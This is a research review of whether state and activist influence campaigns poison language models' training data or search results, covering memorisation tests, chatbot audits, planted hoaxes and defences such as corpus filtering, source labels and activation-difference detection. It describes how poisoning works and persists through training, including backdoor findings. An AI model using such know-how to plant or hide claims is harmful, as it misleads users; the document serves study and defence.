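DFRLab looked for campaign text inside a model with a text-completion test, which gives the model the opening sentence of a known article and checks whether it continues with the rest. A model can't produce several sentences of a news article word for word by chance, so a close match is good evidence that the text was in its training data. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, because post-training makes this kind of recall harder to see in assistants and few base models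 of that size are public.

The test covered Russian and Chinese material. Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian campaign whose websites include Reliable Russian News. Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names.

| Text | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
|---|---|---|
| RT article of January 2023 about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
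| Reliable Russian News (Doppelgänger) | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Nothing reproduced |
| News pages from Glassbridge sites | Empty shells on the pages checked | Nothing reproduced |
| Press release from Chinese state television about its Iraq War documentary, March 2023 | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |
| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Nearly all too recent to test |

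Common Crawl's archive lacks the text of the Glassbridge articles because that text loads only when a browser runs a script, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. The firms presumably kept their articles out of the archive by accident, because they wanted a modern-looking website. The press releases on the same sites don't need a script, so the crawler could save their text. Llama also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by Glassbridge-linked firms, details it was very unlikely to produce by chance.

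A model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims when answering questions. Given the first sentence of an RT article, a base model is most likely to continue with the rest of that article, and it might recite a fact-check just as accurately. A model could reproduce one of the planted pages about the Danube and still name the Volga when asked for Europe's longest river. To find out whether the RT article changed Llama's answers, researchers would need to ask neutral questions about the laboratories and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the article. DFRLab didn't do this, and the comparison would require training a new model, which is expensive.

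A failed test doesn't show that the text was absent from the training data either. DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that a model won't necessarily train on a page just because Common Crawl archived it. That is true, since Meta filters its data, but the test doesn't show whether Meta removed the pages or the model trained on them without memorising them. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on repetition. The nearly 10,000 pages presumably held many different articles with few copies of each, whereas the 17 captures were all of one article.

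Models can also learn a claim without memorising any document that contains it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, paraphrases ended up working about as well as identical copies. A campaign that expresses one claim in many ways could therefore influence a model without a completion test detecting it.

Even a successful test doesn't identify the website that supplied the text. DFRLab's explanation that heavy archiving led to the recall is incomplete, because seventeen captures of one page are duplicates and a developer would normally keep only one. Copies of the RT article on other sites may have survived deduplication and contributed more. The press release probably also appeared on many sites, since companies pay distribution services to spread such text.

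This will be a problem for future tests of the Pravda network, because its articles are copies. If a newer model recites a report from the state news agency TASS, the text could have come from TASS, a Pravda site or anyone else who reprinted it. The evidence that it came from the network would be much stronger if the model reproduced a whole passage with the network's translation errors. For example, the American Sunlight Project noticed that Pravda sites often spell BRICS, the group of countries that includes Brazil and Russia, as "BRIKS", after the Russian spelling.

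A model can produce wording similar to a document's without having memorized it, especially when the text is short. The *TildeOpen LLM* team ran a completion test on their own model and examined the 51 documents with the highest scores. Most were translations or computer code, whose wording is easy to predict. Four texts of around 75 words scored high because the model had written about the same subject, and two web pages did because it had repeated standard page headers. One long medical document had appeared several times in the training data. These findings don't undermine the RT result, where the match was long and nearly exact.

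DFRLab doesn't say how many articles it tried, or compare campaign text with ordinary news of the same age. Readers therefore can't tell whether Llama memorized Russian state media unusually well or only as well as any widely copied article. Waight and colleagues included such a comparison when they tested slogans from Chinese state media.

The most important limitation is that the model's training data ends in December 2023, while about four fifths of the articles in CheckFirst's collection appeared in 2025 or 2026. The audit shows that Russian state media can get into a model's memory and that Pravda pages are now in the archive from which many corpora come, but no public test has shown that those pages have entered a model's memory. DFRLab nevertheless writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that Pravda text will almost certainly skew future answers. It supports this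 with the 250-document finding, but that finding applies to backdoors.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) report in *LLM grooming, measured* that chatbots sometimes cite Pravda pages they find through live search. These citations are evidence of retrieval and don't show whether Pravda text affected the models' weights.

### Plans and contracts that mention chatbots

Documents make the intention behind some campaigns much clearer. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions. One plan proposed cloning Wikipedia to create an Armenian reference site and having editors insert narratives friendly to Russia into its most popular pages. According to another plan, aimed at Germany, 200,000 web pages already existed. Its target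 was to "train" six AI platforms a month with edited articles.

European officials and researchers believe the files are genuine. Baker and Bengani also used internet address records to confirm that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots existed. They found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia. A hosting company suspended the three sites in June 2026.

The plan doesn't explain what "training" a platform means. Outsiders can't train six commercial chatbots in a month, so its writers may have meant getting articles into chatbots' search results, or they may have written the target to impress their clients. The German document doesn't name its websites, so researchers can't look for them in a crawl. The files show an intention to influence AI systems, but nothing yet shows that a model learned from the pages.

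The Israeli government has paid for similar work under contracts that American law requires its agents to disclose. Responsible Statecraft reported that the firm Clock Tower X had agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The original contract was worth $6 million, and the Quincy Institute (2026) gives a later value of $46.5 million, which includes other work. Most of the firm's sites average a few hundred visitors a month. In the Pravda case, low readership was only a clue that the sites were aimed at chatbots, but Clock Tower X committed in writing to affecting them.

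Antipov (2026), in *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира*, reports that Common Crawl captured pages from the firm's ten sites 912 times between January and June 2026. This count can include the same page more than once. Nobody has shown that a model trained on these pages, and the contract's wording would apply equally to answers based on live search.

A second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute, presents itself as a research centre. According to Antipov, it published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words in nine days, and most of the titles are questions someone might ask a chatbot. The American company behind it, Piro, sells a service for making text suitable for language models. After journalists wrote about the project, the institute disclosed its funding on its site but said that the sponsor doesn't choose topics or approve conclusions. Antipov found no evidence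 that the institute's reports had entered any model's training data.

These reports would be hard to study as false claims. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), which Piro's side had to file with the US Justice Department, opens by stressing that no court has entered a verdict. A statement like that can be accurate and still draw attention away from other evidence. If such text influenced a model, it would probably change what the model emphasizes, which is as hard to prove as a planted brand preference.

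### Activists who want to spoil the data

Opponents of AI often state their aim openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes people who publish misleading material, hoping that future models will learn from it and become less useful. Most of them don't care which falsehood a model learns, so they have no single claim to repeat thousands of times.

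Their best-known success affected an AI search summary, not a model's training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. The AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim for a while. Such summaries draw on current web pages, and the error has since disappeared. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire.

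The evidence that activists' text reaches crawls is stronger. As described earlier, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found some in Common Crawl and a single page in FineWeb, but neither finding shows that the text affected a model. The rabies story is also unlikely to become a lasting false belief, because it would have to compete with all later news about Trump.

### A mistake that spread without a campaign

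The clearest example of an error passing from web text into models seems to be an accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but doesn't exist. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a chemist noticed the phrase in published papers in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, suggested that software had created it by joining words across the two columns of a 1959 article. The phrase then appeared in more papers, most with authors in Iran.

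Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase into language models and called it a "digital fossil" in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. They found it in the output of GPT-3 but not of older models, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. They concluded that it probably entered through Common Crawl, which would also explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced it. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's training data, so they inferred the route from the dates and the contents of the public archive.

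Unlike most planted claims, "vegetative electron microscopy" would have been contradicted by almost no pages before people noticed the mistake, because nobody had a reason to write that it isn't real. The phrase also appeared in scientific papers, which developers value and quality filters tend to keep. A campaign could imitate this by inventing a technical term or an obscure event instead of contradicting a well-known fact, but the invention would spread only if other people found a reason to repeat it.

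## What audits of deployed chatbots show

Several organisations have audited commercial chatbots by asking them about false claims that researchers had already traced to a government or its supporters. In one audit the chatbots supported the claims in 5 percent of answers, and in another they repeated them in about 70 percent. Most of the gap comes from how the auditors chose their questions and what they counted as a failure. Nearly all the chatbots could search the web, so a false answer may have come from a page the chatbot had just opened rather than from its training data.

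### The report that set off the debate

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the best-known audit in March 2025. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. The audit tested 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025, according to heise's *Poisoning training data*. NewsGuard has used three kinds of prompt in other audits, which flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* lists as innocent, leading and malign. If this audit gave each chatbot one prompt of each kind per story, it would have had 450 answers.

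NewsGuard described the network as a threat to both training data and live search, but its audit could not separate their effects. The ten products included Perplexity's search engine as well as ordinary chatbots, and the 33 percent figure is an average across all ten.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. They also objected that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had worded its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in them. A chatbot can agree with a story it has never seen, so agreement alone isn't evidence of poisoning.

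### Data voids

In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues typed 13 prompts into the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, with four separate runs of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
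|---|---|---|
| 3 on claims that major media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| 5 matching very specific claims in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, which are subjects that few reliable pages cover. A search tool returns the pages that best match a query, and for most subjects those include news reports and reference works. If only Pravda sites mention a particular laboratory, the tool returns Pravda pages, whether or not anyone meant to influence chatbots. Lawfare, a site about law and security, gives the example of "Vuni Palace hotel and casino", a search term for a property in Cyprus that features in false corruption stories. Several chatbots repeated those stories and cited Russian propaganda sites.

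Data voids can also fill over time. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts, including one about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. The failure rate in an audit therefore depends partly on how soon after a story appears the auditors ask about it.

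Data voids convincingly explain the Pravda links, but they don't rule out an effect on training. Planted training text should also work best on obscure subjects, so either route would produce more false answers there. And 17 of the 21 false answers didn't cite a Pravda link as support. They could have come from other websites, from training or from a chatbot going along with the question.

The 5 percent figure is also rough, because all 416 answers came from the same 13 prompts. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers in both cities, and gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported them. Replacing one chatbot or a couple of prompts could have changed the result considerably.

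### What counts as a failure

NewsGuard's own audits show how much the scoring rule matters. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* gives the results of a June 2024 audit of ten chatbots, and NewsGuard (2025) reports a June 2025 audit of 11 chatbots that used different stories.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 181 of 570 (32%) | 94 of 330 (28%) |
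| Didn't answer | 144 (25%) | 38 (12%) |
| Debunked the claim | 245 (43%) | 198 (60%) |
| Published failure rate | 32% | 40% |

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure in 2025 but not in 2024. Its published failure rate rose by eight percentage points, even though the chatbots repeated false claims slightly less often and debunked them much more often.

The Global Disinformation Index reports the highest rate in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with web search and analysed 128 answers from each about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

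GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer attributes the claim to someone and adds a warning. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from finding no evidence of a takeover to stating it as fact.

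Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20 percent for Claude and 34 percent for Mistral. These rates are still high, but much lower than 70 percent.

The British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, German and French for five models. One claim was that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Miller (2026), who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models gave about 3,000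 answers.

In 16.6 percent of answers, the model endorsed the foundation's claims or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate. It rejected the claims in some way in 52 percent, and in another 30.9 percent it discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Counting this last group as failures would raise the failure rate from 16.6 to 47.5 percent, but an answer can omit the sanctions and still be accurate.

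NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used one of the stricter scoring rules. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and put the questions to six chatbots with web access. To pass, an answer had to debunk the claim by correcting it at the start, analysing it accurately and reaching the right conclusion. The chatbots still passed about three quarters of the time.

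Meta AI gave one of the answers that NPR didn't accept as a debunk. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a fake video impersonating the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI couldn't find official confirmation.

### Which questions the auditors ask

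Claude's answer about Volnoye would probably have counted against it under NPR's rule too, so differences in scoring explain little of the gap between NPR's result and GDI's. The difference in questions is a better explanation. GDI built its questions from claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. NPR used claims that had spread on both websites and social media and that NewsGuard had already fact-checked. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot corrected the false premise.

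GDI's sample may also be smaller than it looks. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, each model's 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

Neither audit estimates how often ordinary users get false answers, because the auditors deliberately chose questions about propaganda. Google told NPR that people rarely ask such questions. The best evidence on more typical questions comes from *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December. Greene and Shapiro used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, put them to five models and score nearly 90,000 answers.

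Fewer than 10 percent of answers to questions based on propaganda aligned with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. When the models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. No model did best on every measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely aligned with them.

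The way auditors picked their questions explains the high rates in many earlier audits better than small samples do. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, an article about the study, Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they lacked scale. Small samples do give unreliable results. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), for instance, asked each of five chatbots four provocative questions, so changing one question could move a chatbot's score by 25 points. But small samples should produce rates that are too low about as often as too high.

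The low average is also compatible with GDI's result. Suppose a chatbot fails on 70 percent of questions that fall into data voids and 5 percent of all others. If 5 percent of questions fall into data voids, its overall failure rate would be about 8 percent. Someone who asked about poorly covered topics, such as villages near the front line, would still see many false answers.

Audit results also depend on which product is tested. Demos tested models, some of them small or old, through the interfaces that software developers use. OpenAI objected that GPT-4.1 mini had been available only to developers and that it had since retired the model. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. Among products that ordinary people use, NPR found that the AI summaries above search results did much worse than chatbots, and that Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims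 most of the time.

### Counting sources instead of false answers

Some auditors count which sources a chatbot cites, partly because that is easier than judging slant. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, takes this approach because there is no universal standard for evaluating bias. FDD chose not to examine whether foreign powers had poisoned training data. It notes that many leading newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers, so a chatbot can cite free state media even on subjects those newspapers cover in depth.

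Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations, and most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

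The answers were generally factual, so the 34.6 percent can't be compared with NewsGuard's 33 percent for false claims. However, they rarely told readers that a source had links to a state. Citations of state-linked sources didn't increase before the election, which suggests to the researchers that the citations resulted mainly from how the assistants choose sources, not from a coordinated campaign. The researchers found a similar pattern around Sweden's 2026 election, when 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers cited such sources.

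Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, but Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links only on obscure ones. Both findings are probably right. Russian state media cover most major events in Russian, so they match almost any Russian-language query, while a Pravda page may appear only when little else is available. Data voids therefore explain some citations of propaganda, but not all.

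The language effect also seems to depend on which languages the auditors compare. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 prompts in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, as The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased in Russia's favour were more likely to produce such citations. ISD's *Talking Points* says that the language of the question made little difference, but ISD didn't test Russian, the language with the highest rate in Latvia. Questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of those sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees.

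Counting links can miss sources. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to trace claims to their sources. A link also doesn't show that a chatbot's answer agrees with the linked page. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found most chatbots give users access to material from Russian outlets under EU sanctions. This finding matters mainly for enforcing the sanctions.

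The table compares the main audits. Apart from some of the chatbots that NewsGuard tested, all the systems appear to have had web search.

| Audit | Size | Source of the questions | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, from Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 stories, 10 chatbots | False stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | NewsGuard, widely debunked claims and obscure Pravda claims | Supporting the claim | 5% |
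| Demos, from Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims, 5 models, about 3,000 answers | Ten articles by one sanctioned organisation | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | 30 questions, 6 chatbots, 180 answers | 15 recent claims from Russia, China and Iran | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |
| GDI | 2 models, 128 answers each | Data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
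| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 4 assistants, 18,263 answers | Latvia's 2026 election | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | Aligning with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### A disease that doesn't exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by too much screen light, to see how chatbots would respond to a planted claim. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team began publishing about it in early 2024, in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed). The papers had obvious signs that they were fake. The lead author's name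 translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper said that it was entirely made up.

By April 2024, Copilot was describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition, and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Chatbots sometimes mentioned the condition without being asked about it. When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids and a lot of screen time, a chatbot suggested bixonimania after ruling out more common explanations such as allergies.

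In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the researcher explains the result mainly through Common Crawl and training data, though she also mentions chatbots' access to live information. The dates suggest that the chatbots found the claim through live search, because training would have required three companies to collect the pages, train models on them and release the models within about four months. The disease's name was also a data void, since nobody had used it before and a search could only return the team's own text.

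By contrast, GPT-3 produced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" and couldn't search the web, so the phrase must have come from its training. The results of the bixonimania test would be harder to interpret if it were repeated now, because a newer model could have trained on a peer-reviewed paper that has since cited the condition as real, or on the news stories and Wikipedia article that describe the hoax.

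Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, they must have retrieved the page rather than learned the claim in training, because developers don't train and release new models within a day.

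### Telling retrieval from training

The simplest way to tell whether a chatbot's false answers come from its training data or from web search is to ask every question twice, with search on and with search off. If the false answers disappear when search is off, they came from search. Links in an answer don't prove that it came from search, because a chatbot with search on still relies partly on what it learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5 percent of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of web research, without web access.

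How much a chatbot's accuracy depends on its search results probably varies with the subject. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested six models with search tools on questions about the daily news. Most wrong answers occurred because the models had retrieved unhelpful articles.

flyingpenguin criticises Demos for not checking whether its models had remembered the foundation's claims from training. Demos did find 437 different links to the foundation's material, which is good evidence of retrieval, but a model could also have remembered a claim and then found a page to support it. The blog makes a stronger point about intent. Demos treated a setting that lets search engines quote pages without limit as a sign that the foundation was targeting AI. A common WordPress plugin adds the same setting automatically, and it also appears on Demos's own website.

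Even with search switched off, a model may repeat a false claim because it is agreeing with a leading question or guessing, rather than because it learned the claim in training. Auditors can allow for this by comparing the model's responses to claims that appeared before its training data ends with its responses to claims that appeared afterwards.

| When the claim first appeared | Possible causes of a false answer with search off | Possible causes with search on |
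|---|---|---|
| Before the training data ends | Training, agreement or guessing | Training, retrieval, agreement or guessing |
| After the training data ends | Agreement or guessing | Retrieval, agreement or guessing |

Suppose that with search off, a model repeats 12 percent of the older claims and 8 percent of the newer ones. It can't have learned the newer claims in training, so it repeats that 8 percent by agreeing or guessing. The four-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of training, if both sets of claims are equally plausible and obscure. That estimate could be too low, because older claims have had more time to attract fact-checks, which the model may also have trained on.

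None of the audits in the table includes this comparison. NewsGuard's 15 stories spanned almost three years, so some probably appeared before a given chatbot's training cutoff and others after it. The claims in NPR's audit first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the testers asked about them in mid-July. The monastery story was about a month old by then, so the chatbots almost certainly found it through search.

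Base models would allow a more direct test because post-training hasn't taught them to refuse questions or please users. Researchers could give them paired comparisons or a completion test like DFRLab's, but companies rarely release the base models behind the audited chatbots. ISD concluded that limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether campaigns are influencing models on a large scale.

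Auditors can also remove particular sources from search and see whether the answers change. GDI tried this with Claude, using a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the result suggests that many of the false answers didn't depend on the listed sites. Claude may have found the same claims on other sites, learned them in training or just accepted what the questions implied.

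## What removes or weakens planted claims

A developer can stop a chatbot from citing a website by blocking the site in the chatbot's search tool. But the model can also learn the site's claims during training. To prevent or undo that, the developer has to remove the claims from the training data or change the trained model.

### Cleaning the corpus

Developers already exclude whole domains. TildeOpen's developers, for example, removed the Pravda sites before training. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the institute went further for Apertus 1.5, an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. It identified the websites that were blocking common AI crawlers in January 2025 and deleted their pages from every crawl back to 2013. It did this to respect the owners' wishes, but the same method would remove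 a propaganda network's old pages as well as its new ones.

Filtering out listed domains does little to remove copies on other sites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the state-coordinated text in Chinese web data. DFRLab recommends auditing public archives such as Common Crawl before training. Auditors who compare passages, as Waight and colleagues did, can find copies on unlisted sites, but only if they already have the original text.

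Graf and colleagues propose three other measures, none of which they tested:

- Extraction software could remove comments, or put them through stricter filters than the rest of the page.
- Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- They could compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag those with new comments.

The second measure would affect few pages and achieve little. About 0.8 percent of crawled pages allow comments without an account, and dropping them all would lower the estimated success rate for planted comments only from 0.13 to 0.10 percent. The third measure needs an earlier copy of the page, which may not exist for new addresses, and about one in three addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 release were new. Honest readers also post new comments, so a flag would be weak evidence of planting.

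All these measures work better against the planter's own text than against text by people who repeat the claim. If a travel writer reads in a planted comment that the Danube is Europe's longest river and repeats this in a respected magazine, the measures are less likely to remove or weaken the false claim there.

| Measure | Status | Why it misses the magazine article |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding listed domains | In use | The magazine isn't on the list |
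| Auditing public crawls | Tried on known campaigns | The writer has reworded the claim |
| Treating comments separately | Proposed | The claim is now in the article itself |
| Giving trusted sources more weight | Proposed | The magazine's reputation gives the claim more weight |
| Comparing snapshots | Proposed | A new article looks like a normal update |

This happens in practice. "Vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in scientific papers, and Wikipedia articles cite Pravda pages.

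A filter that recognised false statements could catch the magazine article, but fake news classifiers may learn to recognise publishers instead. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found that classifiers trained on a widely used collection of real and fake news did little better than chance on LIAR, a collection of short claims. The claims differed from the news articles in both source and length, so the cause isn't certain. A classifier that has mainly learned publishers would work like a domain list and have the same weakness. Checking facts against a database can raise false alarms, as happened with the medical knowledge graph, and rewriting pages in cleaner prose leaves most planted preferences intact.

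### Telling the model where text came from

Developers usually remove a page's address before training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that a model then has little except writing style to distinguish sources by. Developers can instead put the address, or some other label, in front of each document. The model still learns to predict every token, but it can learn that statements with some labels help more than others to predict the rest of the corpus.

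Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this idea by fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

1. The model trained on questions and answers about famous people, with a random string such as "xyz" in place of each name. Separate statements said whom each string stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, also random strings. Statements with the first tag were always right, and those with the second were always wrong.
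2. The model then trained on statements about new strings, again with both tags but without any questions.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better if their statements had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage showed which tag was reliable. The first stage may have changed the weights so that learning a statement with the reliable tag also improved the answers to related questions. The researchers found some support for this explanation when they compared the weight changes that statements and questions produced. The difference between the tags was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

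Two further results count against using source labels to counter planted claims. When the tags were right about 95 percent of the time, the model learned false statements with the reliable tag more readily than true statements with the unreliable one. A respected magazine's label could therefore make a model more likely to learn a false claim published there. In one test, the model also learned more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. If the result held for web addresses, a planter could get around a bad reputation by registering a new domain.

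Newer work adds source information during pretraining. *KoCo* (2026) describes labels that give each document's source and its place in a wider map of knowledge. Using the labels of reliable sources significantly improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping information such as web addresses in news text had a "modest but consistent" benefit on questions whose right answer depends on the country. These results suggest that a model can learn to give different answers for different sources, but they don't show how well it would resist a false claim planted at thousands of web addresses.

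Repeating a claim may overcome a model's preference for credible sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information attributed to invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. The information was in the prompt, so repetition in training data may not have the same effect.

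Another change to training makes it harder for models to recite long passages word for word. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version of the Swiss model, describes a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves about one token in 50 out of the training objective, so the model never learns to predict those tokens. But a planted claim doesn't depend on exact wording, and the model can still learn it from the remaining tokens. The method could also make planting harder to detect, because DFRLab's test looks for passages that a model can recite.

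### Finding a claim inside the model

A developer who suspects that a model has learned something false could look for signs of it in the model's internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* with 33 models given further training on narrow subjects. Twenty of them had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

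The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and calculated the average difference between the two models' internal states at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into words, and also added them to the model's internal state as it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and adding the differences made the model bring up baking in its answers to unrelated requests.

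An AI agent used these clues to work out what each model had been trained on. With five questions, it identified at least the broad subject in 91 percent of cases. Without the clues, it did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models, because it often identified the subject, such as cakes, without finding all the false facts.

The signal mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated web text into the training data. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents already weakened it considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade fell to 2 or below, where 2 means identifying only the subject. The added text also weakened the false facts themselves in one model, but much less in the others. Planted text in a web corpus is mixed with far more unrelated text than this. The method also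 needs a copy of the model from before it learned the claim, which doesn't exist when the planted text is scattered throughout pretraining.

### Whether only retraining helps

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preference in the larger models that Graf and colleagues trained, so the evidence doesn't support DFRLab's claim that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". But the preferences and errors that Zhang and colleagues planted still had a measurable effect after two stages of post-training, and Hu and colleagues warn developers not to assume that post-training will clean up a poisoned model.

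How a model learns something may affect how much later training weakens it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two models that had learned the same kind of behaviour, one of which had an extra stage of training on documents before fine-tuning. Later training on harmless, unrelated data weakened the behaviour much less in the model with the extra stage. The comparison used a single training run and tested behaviour rather than facts, but it may be relevant to planted claims because models also learn those from documents.

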